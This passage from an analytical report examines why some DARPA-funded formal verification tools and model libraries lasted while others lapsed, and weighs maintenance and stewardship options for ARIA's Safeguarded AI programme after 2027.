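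Model libraries can have active maintainers outside government programs. Modelica's public list of free libraries includes ExternalMedia, which provides fluid properties and had a new release in November 2025. The same list gives no date later than 2016 for ExternalMemoryLib, a tool for storing data during a simulation. The list helps users avoid abandoned software, but it doesn't show whether a model's figures for an engine are still right.

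### Reusing an engine model after ten years

Suppose an engineer in 2024 finds a C2M2L engine model from 2014 and wants to use it in a 20-tonne tracked vehicle. The vehicle must climb a slope that rises 3 metres for every 10 metres of horizontal distance. These figures are invented.

The model gives the engine's torque, T, as 1,700 newton metres. The gears multiply torque by i = 25, a share η = 0.85 of it survives friction, and the wheel that drives the track has a radius r of 0.5 metres. The force pushing the vehicle forward is

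F = T × i × η / r = 1,700 × 25 × 0.85 / 0.5 = 72,250 newtons

Gravity and the resistance of the ground push back. If the slope's angle is θ and ground resistance is 4 percent of the force pressing the vehicle onto the slope, the force needed is

20,000 × 9.81 × (sin θ + 0.04 cos θ) ≈ 63,900 newtons

The design passes with about 13 percent to spare. But the manufacturer has since changed the engine to meet new emissions rules, and its torque has fallen by 15 percent. The real force is now about 61,400 newtons, too little for the vehicle to climb the slope, but the archived model still runs and gives a passing result.

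Missing units could cause the opposite mistake. The same torque is 1,254 pound-feet in customary American units. If the file contained that number without its unit and the engineer read it as newton metres, the calculated force would be about 53,300 newtons. The engineer might reject an engine that had been powerful enough in 2014.

For a requirement on acceleration, the engineer also needs a solver, a program that calculates the motion in small steps of time. The engine's speed ω follows an equation such as

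J × dω/dt = T(ω) − L

where J measures how hard the moving parts are to speed up, T(ω) is the torque at each speed and L is the load. Another solver, or the same one with different settings, may give a slightly different answer. This matters if the 2014 design passed by only a tenth of a second. To find out whether a difference comes from the solver or from the model, the engineer would first have to reproduce the old result with the old software.

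| What the engineer needs | Why | What the public record offers |
|---|---|---|
| The engine model | Without it there is nothing to reuse | No engine model in the listings described above |
| Units and connections | To read the torque correctly and attach the gearbox | The 2014 component specification, probably |
| Assumptions and operating range | The torque may hold only for a warm engine at sea level | A general requirement to record them; no record for a particular engine |
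| Calibration data | To tell whether the torque came from a test bench or a sales brochure | None found in the listings |
| The exact engine version | To learn whether the manufacturer has changed it | Unclear; it would probably be in the model itself |
| Solver, settings and software versions | To reproduce the 2014 result | Source code for the FANG tools, but not a complete list of outside software |

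Even with the original file, the engineer would have to ask the manufacturer for current measurements. The engineer would probably save time by building a new model from those measurements and using the archived specification as a checklist. The old model would still be useful for comparison if it came with its test data, because the engineer could then check whether its equations had ever matched a real engine.

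## What separates the work that lasted from the work that did not?

DARPA paid for both the vehicle library and the corrections to the PDF standard, but only the corrections are clearly still in use. The table compares these two cases with ten others.

A fragile dependency here means outside software or hardware that changes independently of an artifact and can stop it from building, running or matching the real world. The counts are minimums because few projects publish a full list of their dependencies.

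| Artifact and type | Outcome | First paying user outside research | Money after the program | Licence | Fragile dependencies | Did the original team stay together? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| seL4: verified kernel | Adopted; less clear for the proofs | Defence companies, by about 2018 | DARPA, other agencies, companies | Open source since 2014 | 2: Isabelle, processor designs | Partly; many moved to seL4 companies |
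| AGREE and Resolute: analysis tools | Successor funding | None known | DARPA and other agencies | Open source | 2: AADL tools, solvers | Largely |
| Ivory and Tower: languages | Dormant | None known | Unknown | Open source; Ivory's is permissive | 2: GHC, Haskell libraries | Unclear; Galois is still in business |
| SMACCMPilot: autopilot | Dormant | None known | None known | Open source | 5: as above, plus Ivory, Tower and a flight board | Unclear |
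| eChronos: operating system | Dormant | None known | None known | AGPLv3 | 1: supported chips | No |
| PDF corrections: specification | Adopted | PDF software companies, in staff time | Industry and sponsors | Free to read | 0 | Yes |
| Arlington PDF Model: specification | Adopted, on thin evidence | BFO uses it; payment unknown | Probably the PDF Association | Open source | 0 for the tables | Yes |
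| RISC-V model: specification | Adopted | RISC-V International | RISC-V International, research grants | Open source | 1: Sail compiler | Partly |
| Cryptol and SAW: language and tool | Adopted | US agencies, from 1999 | Agencies, Amazon | Cryptol closed at first, open since 2014 | 4: GHC, solvers, Rust compiler, LLVM | The company did |
| CAMET: analysis tools | Successor funding | US Army | Army, subscriptions | Free for small groups; paid support | 1: AADL tools | Unclear |
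| OpenMETA: design software | Unclear since 2019 | Unclear | Unclear | Open source | 37 outside tools | Partly, at Metamorph |
| C2M2L: model library | Unknown | None known | None known | Unclear | 2: Modelica tools, manufacturers' products | Unclear |

### Users and funders

Explaining the success of the five adopted artifacts by their outside users is partly circular, because outside use is part of what "adopted" means. A fairer test of whether demand mattered is whether the need existed before anyone knew how the project would turn out. It did for Cryptol, which a government agency asked for before Galois had written it. Companies that sell PDF software also needed to agree on the format long before DARPA took an interest in it.

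GAO found something similar in a random sample of ten DARPA programs. The two factors that mattered most for transition were military or commercial demand and a link to a research area in which DARPA had a sustained interest. Both were generally visible when a program started. GAO also reviewed 44 completed projects from the Defense Department's Rapid Innovation Program. Half had reached their users, and GAO found that having a committed military user and mature technology at the outset helped. Neither sample was limited to formal methods, and in both reviews GAO assessed the handover, not what happened to the technology years later.

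Users sustain a tool only if they continue to need it. Most users of DARPA's vehicle design tools had come for a single competition. Boeing and a Czech hackerspace were outside users of Ivory, but neither is known to have paid for its upkeep after HACMS. Cryptol's users, by contrast, have to check new encryption equipment every year.

Continued funding can sustain an artifact that has no users outside research. AGREE and Resolute have no known outside customers, but DARPA kept them going by starting another program that needed them. CHERI also had continued funding, through overlapping grants. But the funding has to pay for work on the artifact itself. Galois and Trustworthy Systems both kept working for DARPA after HACMS, and neither is known to have spent any of that money on Ivory or eChronos.

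### Standards bodies, licences and dependencies

Standards bodies took over two of the most durable artifacts in the table, the PDF corrections and the RISC-V model. Those bodies' members sell products that have to work together, so they lose money if the specification is wrong. Official status alone does not protect a specification, as the withdrawn American requirements for separation kernels show. seL4 and Cryptol found users without becoming standards.

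An open licence explains little of the difference, because nearly everything in the table has one. Ivory's licence let anyone use, change and sell it, but nobody is known to have maintained it after 2019. Cryptol found hundreds of government users while it was closed source. *Formalizing UML State Machines for Automated Verification* (2024), a survey of tools that check a common kind of software design diagram, lists one tool, vUML, as open source but no longer available anywhere.

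The licence matters most when an artifact has to change hands, as seL4 did after CSIRO withdrew. A restrictive open licence can also put users off, as eChronos's may have done.

Dependencies affect how much work upkeep takes more than whether a project lasts. It helps that the PDF corrections have none, but eChronos had few and is dormant, while SAW has at least four and Galois still updates it. Dependencies become a problem when nobody funds the upkeep. *A case study in formal verification of a Java program* (2018) describes many of the academic tools for checking Java as abandoned. Two, LOOP and JACK, had disappeared, others did not support recent versions of Java, and most were hard to set up because of broken installers or undocumented requirements. The paper recommends that tools at least be able to read newer compiled Java files and report clearly which features they can't handle. That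 would have taken far less work than fully supporting each new version.

### Teams and head starts

CADP, a French toolbox for analysing systems whose parts run at the same time, shows what a stable team can do. According to *Is CADP an Applicable Formal Method?* (2021), a small group with limited resources has developed it for the long run and always intended it for real users. When the developers remove a component, they supply an equivalent, along with scripts that keep the old commands working. No one has announced a similar replacement for users of SAW's Heapster.

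Depending on one group is also a risk. The Ultimate family of verification tools comes from Andreas Podelski's group in Freiburg. In *Find, Use, and Conserve Tools for Formal Methods*, a talk at a celebration of Podelski's work, Beyer (2024) called it an "open problem" that Podelski might one day stop coming to the university.

The HACMS cases do not fit well with the explanation that work lasts when its team stays together. Galois stayed in business, with Haskell programmers on its staff, but let Ivory lapse. seL4 lost much of its original team and survived because other organisations hired some of those people to continue the work. Paying people who know the software to keep working on it seems to matter more than having them all at one employer.

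seL4 also had a head start, with a finished proof three years before HACMS began. That would suggest that programs should extend existing artifacts instead of creating new ones. But Resolute was new in HACMS, DARPA's money helped create the Arlington model, and both are still in use. Any advantage of age is also hard to separate from selection. The older artifacts that helped persuade DARPA to fund HACMS had already passed a hard test. Nobody brought the failed kernels of 2009 into HACMS.

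### How many verification tools survive?

These twelve cases cannot provide a survival rate because they were chosen for being documented. Surveys of research tools come closer to providing one, but most of the tools they cover were university prototypes, not products of government programs.

*Formalizing UML State Machines for Automated Verification* checked 11 tools and found only 4 still available. The search covered the published addresses, search engines, code repositories and long-term archives. Two of the four date from 2017 or later, so only two of the nine older tools were left. One of the lost tools, USMMC, was only about a decade old. Its developer wrote it for her doctorate, her university deleted her data after she graduated, and her own backups were lost over the years. A free deposit in a public archive would have helped, unlike any adoption policy.

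Demand may have been weak from the start. The same survey cites interviews with 50 software professionals, 35 of whom did not use these design diagrams at all. *Tool Support of Formal Methods for Privacy by Design* (2019) also found little shared use of tools in another field. Only four tools appeared in more than one of the papers it reviewed, and only one, Alloy, had users in more than one research group.

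A larger collection covers more than 420 tools from papers at CAV and TACAS, two leading verification conferences. According to a summary on the website of WG 2.11, an international working group on program generation, some tools had become inaccessible within a year or two of publication, while others still received regular updates. The summary gives no proportions. *Extract, model, refine* (Lathouwers, Liu and Zaytsev, 2025) describes a data set of over 400 tools that includes the date of each tool's last change, recorded automatically. Someone could use those dates to estimate how many tools are no longer updated.

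Specialists mostly agree that maintenance is a problem. *The 2020 Expert Survey on Formal Methods* (Garavel, ter Beek and van de Pol, 2020) received replies from 130 of the 170 prominent people in the field who were invited. Asked what limits industrial use, 66.9 percent chose the statement that academic tools "have limitations and are not professionally maintained". Only engineers' lack of training was chosen more often, at 71.5 percent. The statement combines two complaints, and respondents could choose up to 12 answers, so the result doesn't show how many of them think maintenance is the main obstacle. Many commented that universities reward new publications and that there is little money for maintaining tools.

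However, *Systematic Evaluation and Usability Analysis of Formal Tools for Railway System Design* (2021) found most of the 13 tools it examined mature enough for industry and called low maturity a "false barrier". It rates customer support as fully available for 4 of the 13 tools and partly available for the rest. The 13 include some of the best-known tools in the field, such as SPIN, UPPAAL and CADP, so the study shows that good tools exist but does not show that tools usually last. Even a well-maintained tool may fail to find users for other reasons. *Toward Practical Deductive Verification*, a 2025 interview study, reports many human hurdles that verification research has not traditionally addressed.

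### Catalogues that also need upkeep

Researchers have tried for more than twenty years to keep track of these tools, but the catalogues, like the software, have gone unmaintained. Beyer recounts that Yahoda, a website created in 2002, had 67 entries in its last available version, from 2011. Its server is gone, and only the Internet Archive's copy remains. ProVerB listed 384 tools, but when Beyer wrote in 2024, nobody had updated its website or repository for more than a year.

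His own catalogue, FM-Tools, records what someone needs to run each tool. The entry for a 2024 version of Ultimate Automizer gives a permanent identifier for the archived program, the command-line options, and the environment it requires (Ubuntu 22.04 with Java 11). A companion program can use such an entry to build a container, an isolated copy of the right environment, and run the old tool in it.

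Beyer tied the catalogue's upkeep to two annual competitions. Teams must supply a current entry to compete, so the people who know each tool have a reason to keep its entry up to date. RISC-V International similarly requires each new extension to come with an update to the Sail model.

This has held up so far. *Benchmarking and Preserving Tools for Formal Methods* (Beyer, 2025) reports that the FM-Tools catalogue described 91 tools in 2024 and that the software verification competition attracted 62 verifiers the next year. Beyer, Lemberger and Wachowitz (*FM Meets AI*, 2026) have since made more than 60 verifiers and 20 test generators available to AI agents through the catalogue. *FM-Tools Release 2.4* (2026) came out in August. But one group in Munich hosts both the catalogue and the competition websites, and tools that never compete have less reason to be listed.

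### Why the comparison is weak

The twelve rows contain fewer than twelve independent cases. Ivory, Tower and SMACCMPilot, for example, came from one company and lapsed together. With so few separate histories and seven possible explanations, several fit equally well. Cryptol had a stable company behind it, repeated government contracts and a customer with a recurring need, and no one can tell which of these it needed to last.

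Work that lasted is also easier to find, which can inflate the count of survivors, though secrecy can hide some of them. One expert told Garavel and colleagues that "secretive companies" do not publish their successes, and another said that people usually rename a formal-methods tool once it becomes successful.

Even people with access to the records can disagree about whether a program's work lasted. Nextgov's *Watchdog* (2015) reports that DARPA classed one program as having led to "follow-on development", while GAO counted the same program as a failure to transition because its funding had ended.

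The hardest thing to establish is what would have happened without the program. Penten might have used seL4 in its army devices even if HACMS had never existed. The best available study would compare funded projects with similar proposals that narrowly missed funding. DARPA has the list of rejected bids, but no such study of its formal methods programs is known.

### When is it right to let a prototype lapse?

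Many people who fund or do research would not regard a dormant autopilot as a failure. In a 2001 review of forty years of DARPA's work, the Potomac Institute for Policy Studies pointed out that transition is not the agency's only responsibility. In the expert survey, 36.2 percent of respondents thought public research should stop at prototypes and leave professional tools to industry, while 38.5 percent thought universities should develop usable tools because the market is too small for most companies. The rest chose neither answer.

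The case for letting prototypes go is partly a matter of cost. Let u be the yearly cost of upkeep, n the number of years, R the cost of rebuilding the artifact from scratch, and p the probability that someone will need it in that time. Ignoring any harm from the delay, upkeep is worth paying for only if

p × R > n × u

Ivory and Tower took 14 engineer-months to build. If keeping them current had taken one engineer-month a year (an invented figure), upkeep from 2017 to 2026 would have taken nine engineer-months. That would have made sense only if the chance of someone needing them was above 9/14, or about 64 percent. The chance was probably lower because Rust was available.

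The first seL4 proofs took about 240 person-months. Even if their upkeep had occupied one engineer full time for the same nine years, it would have taken 108 person-months, which a 45 percent chance of future need would have justified, and seL4 already had users. By the same reasoning, archiving a copy is nearly always worthwhile, because it takes so little effort that even a small chance of use justifies it.

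This defence works only if the knowledge is passed on. There is good evidence that this happened with some HACMS results. For example, HAMR replaced Trusted Build, and June Andronick moved from the eChronos proofs to Proofcraft. It is much less clear that anything from Ivory influenced Rust or the engineers who now use it.

A funder could find out by revisiting each program after about five years. It would look for later projects that reused a lapsed tool's design, data or staff, and for contracts that paid to build the same thing twice. It could ask whether anyone had tried to use the tool and given up. It would also try to rerun the program's main results from the archived files, because a lesson is worth less if nobody can check it. A note from the original team explaining why it stopped and what to use instead would count in the program's favour.

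SMACCMPilot would probably pass, because the red team's results are on record. The vehicle library is harder to defend, because no measurements from the planned tests of the winning design are known to be public. If DARPA has them, publishing them would still help whoever builds the next library.

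## What will ARIA's programme leave behind, and what do the earlier cases imply for it?

Safeguarded AI has about a year left, so ARIA can still decide who will look after the results. The programme has a budget of £59 million. It started in mid-2024 and is due to finish at the end of 2027, according to *Safeguarded AI*, the thesis that its programme director, Nora Ammann, published in May 2026. The programme aims to build tools that large numbers of AI agents can use to write models, specifications and proofs, and to try the approach on software that many people depend on.

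DARPA inspired ARIA, and Kathleen Fisher, who conceived HACMS, has been ARIA's chief executive since February 2026. When ARIA appointed her, she said she would focus on turning scientific advances into practical results (Lewin, 2025, *Ex-DARPA director to lead UK moonshot factory ARIA*).

### The planned outputs

The theory teams are designing a common mathematical language for models. A drone's behaviour depends on software that jumps between states, a body that moves continuously, random gusts of wind, and perhaps a neural network that steers. Engineers usually describe each of these in a different modelling language. Ammann wants a single foundation for all of them, so that a model of the drone's software can be combined with a model of its flight. She compares this goal to the relational model of 1970, the theory behind SQL databases.

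The language has to express how a system behaves, which behaviour is acceptable, and the evidence that the system keeps to it. Ammann calls this evidence a certificate. Suppose a controller has to keep a drone below a ceiling of 100 metres. Each second it moves the drone halfway from its current height h to a target of 80 metres, and a gust can add up to 5 metres. These figures are invented. The next height, h′, satisfies

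h′ ≤ (h + 80) / 2 + 5

One certificate is the claim that the drone never rises above 90 metres. To check it, a program confirms that the drone starts at or below 90 metres and that a height of at most 90 leads to a next height of at most (90 + 80) / 2 + 5 = 90. The drone therefore stays below the ceiling as long as the model is accurate. For a neural network that steers a real aircraft, the certificate is usually a complicated function that can be very hard to find. The programme leaves that search to AI because a certificate is much easier to check than to find.

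The infrastructure teams are building a store for models, specifications and proofs that checks each proof before it saves anything. In the `put` example, the programmers replaced the definition of `fits` and broke the proof of `in_bounds`. In an ordinary project they could save the new definition and discover the failure a week later. The planned store would reject the new definition until a working proof came with it, and it would recheck only what the change affects. It would also keep failed attempts, which seL4's proof scripts do not record, so a newcomer could see which approaches the original team had tried.

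Once a machine checks the proofs, people have to concentrate on the specifications and assumptions. The interface teams are therefore looking for ways to show reviewers edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions. A good interface would have prompted whoever wrote the first `put` proof to check whether o + m could wrap round.

The last output is verified software, starting with cybersecurity. ARIA's call for proposals, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), offers £20 million for three to six teams of builders and one red team. In each eight-week cycle, the builders spend six weeks building and verifying a component, the red team spends a week attacking it, and the final week is for reviewing the results and choosing the next target. One suggested target is the software that decides which devices may join a private network and what each may reach. Another is the part of SSH, a common tool for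 logging in to remote computers, that reads incoming data and checks who is connecting.

### The funded projects

ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, an August 2026 list of the theory projects, has 22 entries, 7 marked as closed. Together the teams are meant to produce a single definition of the languages, about as long as a dissertation. Mirco Giacobbe at Birmingham is working on certificates for systems that involve chance. Radu Calinescu at York leads ULTIMATE, a framework for modelling and verifying such systems, and Alessandro Abate at Oxford leads SAINT, a project on certifying AI agents. The University of Oxford lists grants of £234,000 for SAINT, £682,000 for a project on probability and £85,000 for one on communication between independent programs.

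Topos Research UK leads another of the theory projects. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* lists Owen Lynch, Sophie Libkind and James Fairbanks among the team's members. All three have worked on AlgebraicJulia, one of the packages in DARPA's ASKEM program. Topos also makes CatColab, an environment for building formal models collaboratively. Ammann includes CatColab among the works that informed the programme, but it is unclear how much of its development ARIA funds.

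ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2025), a call from February of that year, offered £14.2 million to between three and six teams for work on the store and the interfaces. The store work was to last 27 months from June 2025, and the interface work 30 months.

The start-up HASH leads SAILS, the project closest to a model library. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme page from June 2026, the SAILS team interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built a library and mathematical models of the processes the interviewees described. HASH is also working with industrial partners.

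The cybersecurity teams were due to start in September 2026. In early December, ARIA was still promising on its *Safeguarded AI* programme page to announce the successful applicants "in the coming months", and it was accepting further bids.

### From a machine-learning host to cybersecurity

ARIA first planned to fund specialised machine-learning systems that would use the tools. In June 2025 it invited bids for a single £18 million grant to host all of this research. The call, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2025), ruled out companies and universities. The host had to be a British non-profit with strong security and bring at least £3.6 million from other sources.

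ARIA abandoned the selection close to the application deadline of 1 October. David Dalrymple (davidad), the programme's director at the time, discusses the decision in *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an ARIA interview from that November. He says that general AI models had improved faster than he expected, so a team dedicated to developing these abilities seemed much less valuable. He already thought it more likely than not that ARIA would choose none of the applicants. ARIA moved the £18 million to tooling.

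ARIA then cancelled the second phase of the applications and turned to cybersecurity, where it saw a more urgent need. In the cancelled phase, it had intended to choose two to four fields, such as energy or health care, in the summer of 2026 and fund a usable product in each. Projects from the first phase continued to their planned end, and ARIA considered extending a few of them.

By May 2026 Dalrymple had become a technical adviser and Ammann had taken over the programme. DARPA programs also change managers halfway, as HACMS did, but Ammann had helped run ARIA's programme since before it began. ARIA said the tooling teams' contracts, funding and objectives would stay the same.

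Roughly £35.7 million, about 60 percent of the budget, now depends on the tools. The total is made up of £3.5 million for the first published call (ARIA, 2024), £14.2 million for the store and interfaces, and £18 million from the cancelled grant. These are sums that ARIA offered or reassigned, and its actual spending may differ.

### What ARIA has arranged for after 2027

Anyone may use the programme's tools under either the MIT or the Apache 2 licence, both permissive, and may reuse its documents if they credit the source. Teams that patent something must promise not to use the patent aggressively. Ammann describes open or permissive licensing as the default for all tooling. A new steward could therefore take over the code without negotiating with ARIA or the original teams, as UNSW could with seL4.

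ARIA also once planned for maintenance: under the timetable in the June 2025 call, the store and interface teams would finish in August or September 2027 and hand over "code maintenance" to the machine-learning host. When ARIA cancelled the £18 million grant, its tools lost that future maintainer. Dalrymple does not mention this in the interview, and neither does Ammann in the thesis.

The loss may be smaller than it looks. If Dalrymple was right about the applicants, the host would probably never have existed. The call also set no budget or period for maintenance, and an organisation under pressure to produce machine-learning research could easily have made it a low priority. But the host would have needed a plan for long-term income from outside ARIA, and Ivory and eChronos had no such plan.

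Ammann's thesis lists maintenance, documentation, standards, governance and a community of contributors among the things the programme still has to work out. ARIA has made no known commitment on any of them since. This gap matters more for ARIA's programme than it did for HACMS. DARPA could point to two aircraft and two ground vehicles as results of HACMS even if nobody ran their software again, whereas Ammann expects other people to build the most important applications of ARIA's tools after the programme ends.

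The rules for the cybersecurity teams are more specific. Each team owns the software it builds but must publish the specifications and proofs. If a team has taken no steps towards selling or deploying its work within 12 months of finishing, ARIA may give the commercial rights to someone else or require the team to release the code. For teams that finish in November 2027, ARIA could first use this power in November 2028. The rule should discourage teams from leaving useful software unused. It does not require anyone to maintain the software, so a team could sign up one customer, stop working on the software and still comply.

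Publishing the proof but not the code could also cause trouble. An outsider could read the theorem about a network gateway and perhaps check its proof, but could not tell whether the gateway on sale contains the code that the proof describes. After the first update, it might well contain different code. Ammann recognises the general problem and mentions methods for checking a claim without seeing confidential material, but says they need more research.

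ARIA may give a cybersecurity team extra money if the team is ready to deploy its work before the programme ends, and ARIA also offers help finding users, investors and partners. Ammann mentions a possible further call for applications in 2027. The extra money and the further call would both fund new or expanded work, and ARIA has made no comparable offer to the tooling teams.

ARIA's Robot Dexterity programme goes further. ARIA's *Funding* page for November 2026 includes a tender from the programme for a partner to run a hub for robotics companies. The partner has to develop a business model that will sustain the hub after ARIA's initial funding, so ARIA can evidently put such a requirement in a contract when it wants to. The programme is also paying for work on shared standards and benchmarks.

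The £49.8 million Scaling Trust programme could provide successor funding. It pays for open-source tools that help AI agents deal with each other securely, including verification tools. It is due to last three years, and ARIA was still taking bids for one of its main contracts in April 2026, so it should continue well after Safeguarded AI ends. If its teams use the store, they may pay to keep it working, as DARPA's CASE program did for AGREE and Resolute, though ARIA has not said that they will.

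### How the outputs compare with the earlier cases

| Output | Known users outside the programme | Money after 2027 | Licence | Likely dependencies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theory: the language definition | None | None announced | Free to reuse with credit | Few |
| Infrastructure: the store | None | None announced | MIT or Apache 2 | Lean, solvers, cryptographic code, graphics processors |
| Interfaces | None | None announced | MIT or Apache 2 | The store, probably web browsers and AI services |
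| Models, such as HASH's | Industrial partners | Possibly HASH's customers | Unclear | Facts about real supply chains |
| Verified applications | None yet | Unclear | Proofs open, code up to the team | Proof tools and the systems around each component |

The language definition will be the easiest output to keep, because it is a document. But unlike the PDF and RISC-V specifications, it has no companies behind it whose products have to work together, so nobody yet loses money if it is wrong. It could also stop matching the software, as OpenMETA's formal specification could have, if someone changes the store without updating the document.

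The store is most at risk. In its 2025 call, ARIA asked for the store to connect to Lean, several formats for solver results and a particular cryptographic library, all of which change independently of the store. Galois keeps SAW compatible with a similar list because Amazon and government agencies use SAW. The store was intended for the programme's own theory and machine-learning teams, and ARIA has since cancelled the machine-learning work.

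Ammann wants the store to hold structured objects that AI agents can work on directly, instead of text files, which creates another risk. If Lean disappears, people can still open a Lean script from 2026 in any text editor, as they can the tables of the Arlington PDF Model, but they might need the store itself to read its contents. However, each agent would have its own full copy of the data it works on, so the models could survive the loss of a central website. DARPA's vehicle library may have vanished along with its website. Regular exports to plain text would remove most of the risk with little effort.

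ARIA planned to judge the interfaces by reviews from other teams in the programme. This is a sensible way to get useful software quickly, but the reviewers' grants run out at about the same time as the developers'. DARPA's vehicle design tools similarly lost their users after a single competition. An interface also stops being useful if nobody maintains the store it relies on.

Models go out of date as the world changes. If the drone in the example is moved to a windier site, where gusts can add 12 metres, it can climb from 90 metres to (90 + 80) / 2 + 12 = 97 metres after one second and 100.5 after two, which is above the ceiling. The stored certificate still passes because the model still uses 5 metres for gusts. HASH's supply-chain models could go wrong in the same way when a manufacturer opens a factory or a regulator changes a rule. HASH is better placed than the builders of the vehicle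 library because it has industrial partners who would notice. But the cancelled second phase might have paid to turn its models into a product, and HASH now has to find that money elsewhere unless ARIA extends its project.

The verified applications have the best prospects. People already use SSH and private networks, so the need for this software does not depend on the programme. ARIA judges applicants partly on how their software will reach users, and ease of maintenance is one of its measures of success. HACMS had military test vehicles but no buyer who had agreed in advance to use the results.

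The eight-week cycles could make upkeep harder, though. The 65 weeks from the start of September 2026 to the end of November 2027 are enough for seven cycles, with some time to spare. If six teams each chose a new target every cycle, they would leave 42 verified components behind. Some components will probably build on earlier ones, but a team of two to four people could still end the programme responsible for several proofs it finished a year before. ARIA could ask each team to name the one or two components it intends to keep current and to archive the rest.

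### When AI agents are the users

None of the earlier tools was designed mainly for AI agents, which weakens the comparison. A company that trains its engineers to use Cryptol has a reason to keep it, but an agent can learn a new tool from its manual in minutes, so the organisation that runs the agent can switch easily. A tool for agents might therefore gain thousands of users in a month and lose them as quickly.

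AI companies could also become the kind of adopter that formal methods have mostly lacked. Dalrymple expects them to want the toolkit for training, because a proof checker gives a model feedback that is hard to game. If he is right, a few rich companies would have a reason to keep the store working. But they could also copy it under its permissive licence, adapt it and contribute nothing to the public version.

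Results on Lean and Isabelle proofs suggest that agents can already do much of the routine repair work, which would lower the cost of upkeep. Agents would also lower the cost of building a replacement. ARIA has dropped one part of this programme because general AI models were about to make it unnecessary, and they could make the store unnecessary too before a five-year maintenance contract ends.

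DARPA belongs to a defence department that buys aircraft, radios and encryption equipment, while ARIA's parent department mainly funds science and technology. Finding a government customer may therefore be harder in Britain than it was in the American cases.

### What would a steward cost?

Assume that the store and the interfaces need three engineers for five years, and that each costs £150,000 a year including overheads:

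3 × 5 × £150,000 = £2.25 million

This is about 3.8 percent of £59 million. All three inputs are assumptions, since no estimate from ARIA is known. Six engineers would cost £4.5 million, or 7.6 percent. Heavy use of AI would raise the cost further, because ARIA expects each cybersecurity team to spend up to £200,000 on computing in an eight-week cycle, more than the assumed annual cost of an engineer.

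The sum is less than £2.5 million, the smallest grant ARIA expects to give a team of builders. By May 2026 ARIA had allocated all the money for tooling, but not all the money for applications. According to Lewin, ARIA will also receive £1.22 billion from the government between 2027 and 2030, so it could afford the upkeep if it thought the tools were worth keeping.

Whether upkeep is worth paying for depends on the cost of replacing the store and interfaces. If rebuilding them would cost the £14.2 million that ARIA first offered for them, spending £2.25 million on upkeep is worthwhile when the chance that someone will need them within five years is above 2.25 / 14.2, or about 16 percent. If AI agents could rebuild them for less than £2.25 million, upkeep at that price would not be worthwhile even if someone were certain to need them. The cost of upkeep would probably fall too, but nobody knows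 which cost would fall faster, so there is good reason to pay for upkeep a year or two at a time.

| Option | Assumed cost over five years | Main objection |
|---|---|---|
| Named steward with a closing grant | £2.25 million from ARIA | The work may stop when the grant does |
| Existing institution | £2.25 million, at least partly from its own budget | Its priorities may change |
| Company | £450,000 a year from customers | It will keep only what customers pay for |
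| Standards body | £750,000 for one editor, plus members' time | No group of companies needs the standard yet |
| Planned archive | £75,000, for six engineer-months | Nobody corrects or updates anything |

A closing grant is the simplest way to keep the people who know the code. But the American examples are discouraging: neither the US centre of excellence for seL4 nor the institute that received DARPA's vehicle tools is known to have become a lasting steward. ARIA could lower the risk by reviving a condition from the cancelled call, which required the host to raise 20 percent of the grant from others. For a grant of £2.25 million that is £450,000, enough for one of the five years. If a steward could not raise this much, ARIA would learn at fairly little expense that demand was weak.

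The AI Security Institute, an existing government body that tests advanced AI models, could afford to maintain ARIA's tools. The government promised it another £120 million in October 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, and the assumed cost of upkeep is less than 2 percent of that. But its job is to test models, and there is no public sign that it wants to maintain the tools. If it took them on without depending on them, they would be easy to cut in a bad year, as seL4 was at CSIRO. A university would be closer to the subject but would rely on research grants, as the Cambridge group behind the Sail compiler does.

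A company might find its first customer in government. A £180 million scheme to buy from British AI firms made its first two awards in December 2026, for military AI and cheaper computing, according to the Cabinet Office's *British AI to strengthen defence and cut government costs*. The winners keep the intellectual property they create. A firm selling support for ARIA's store at Galois's prices for CAMET would need about seven client organisations, each with five paying users, to earn £450,000 a year (at about $1.35 to the pound). A useful tool could plausibly attract that many, though Galois doesn't say how many customers it has. A company could also drop the parts that only researchers use, as Galois dropped Heapster.

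A standards body would be better suited to the language definition than to the software. RISC-V International took over a model that its members could already test their chips against, so ARIA would first need at least two independent programs that read and write the language. Without them, a committee could work for years on a document that nobody uses.

Whichever of these it chooses, ARIA should make an archive, because an archive costs little. It should include the exact version of every tool, a container in which the proofs still run, and a plain-text export of the store. It should also include the data behind each model and the red team's reports, with anything dangerous removed. A short note from each team on what it would do next would save a successor weeks of work.

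The most sensible plan is probably to archive everything and award a closing grant for the store and interfaces, paid a year at a time and only if somebody outside the programme is using them. The steward should overlap with the original developers for a few months. The store's developers are due to finish in about September 2027, so the steward would need to be in place by June. ARIA allowed a little over three months between opening its cybersecurity call and the planned start of work, and about six months for the cancelled £18 million grant. On similar timetables, it would have to invite bids for the steward's role between December 2026 and early March 2027.
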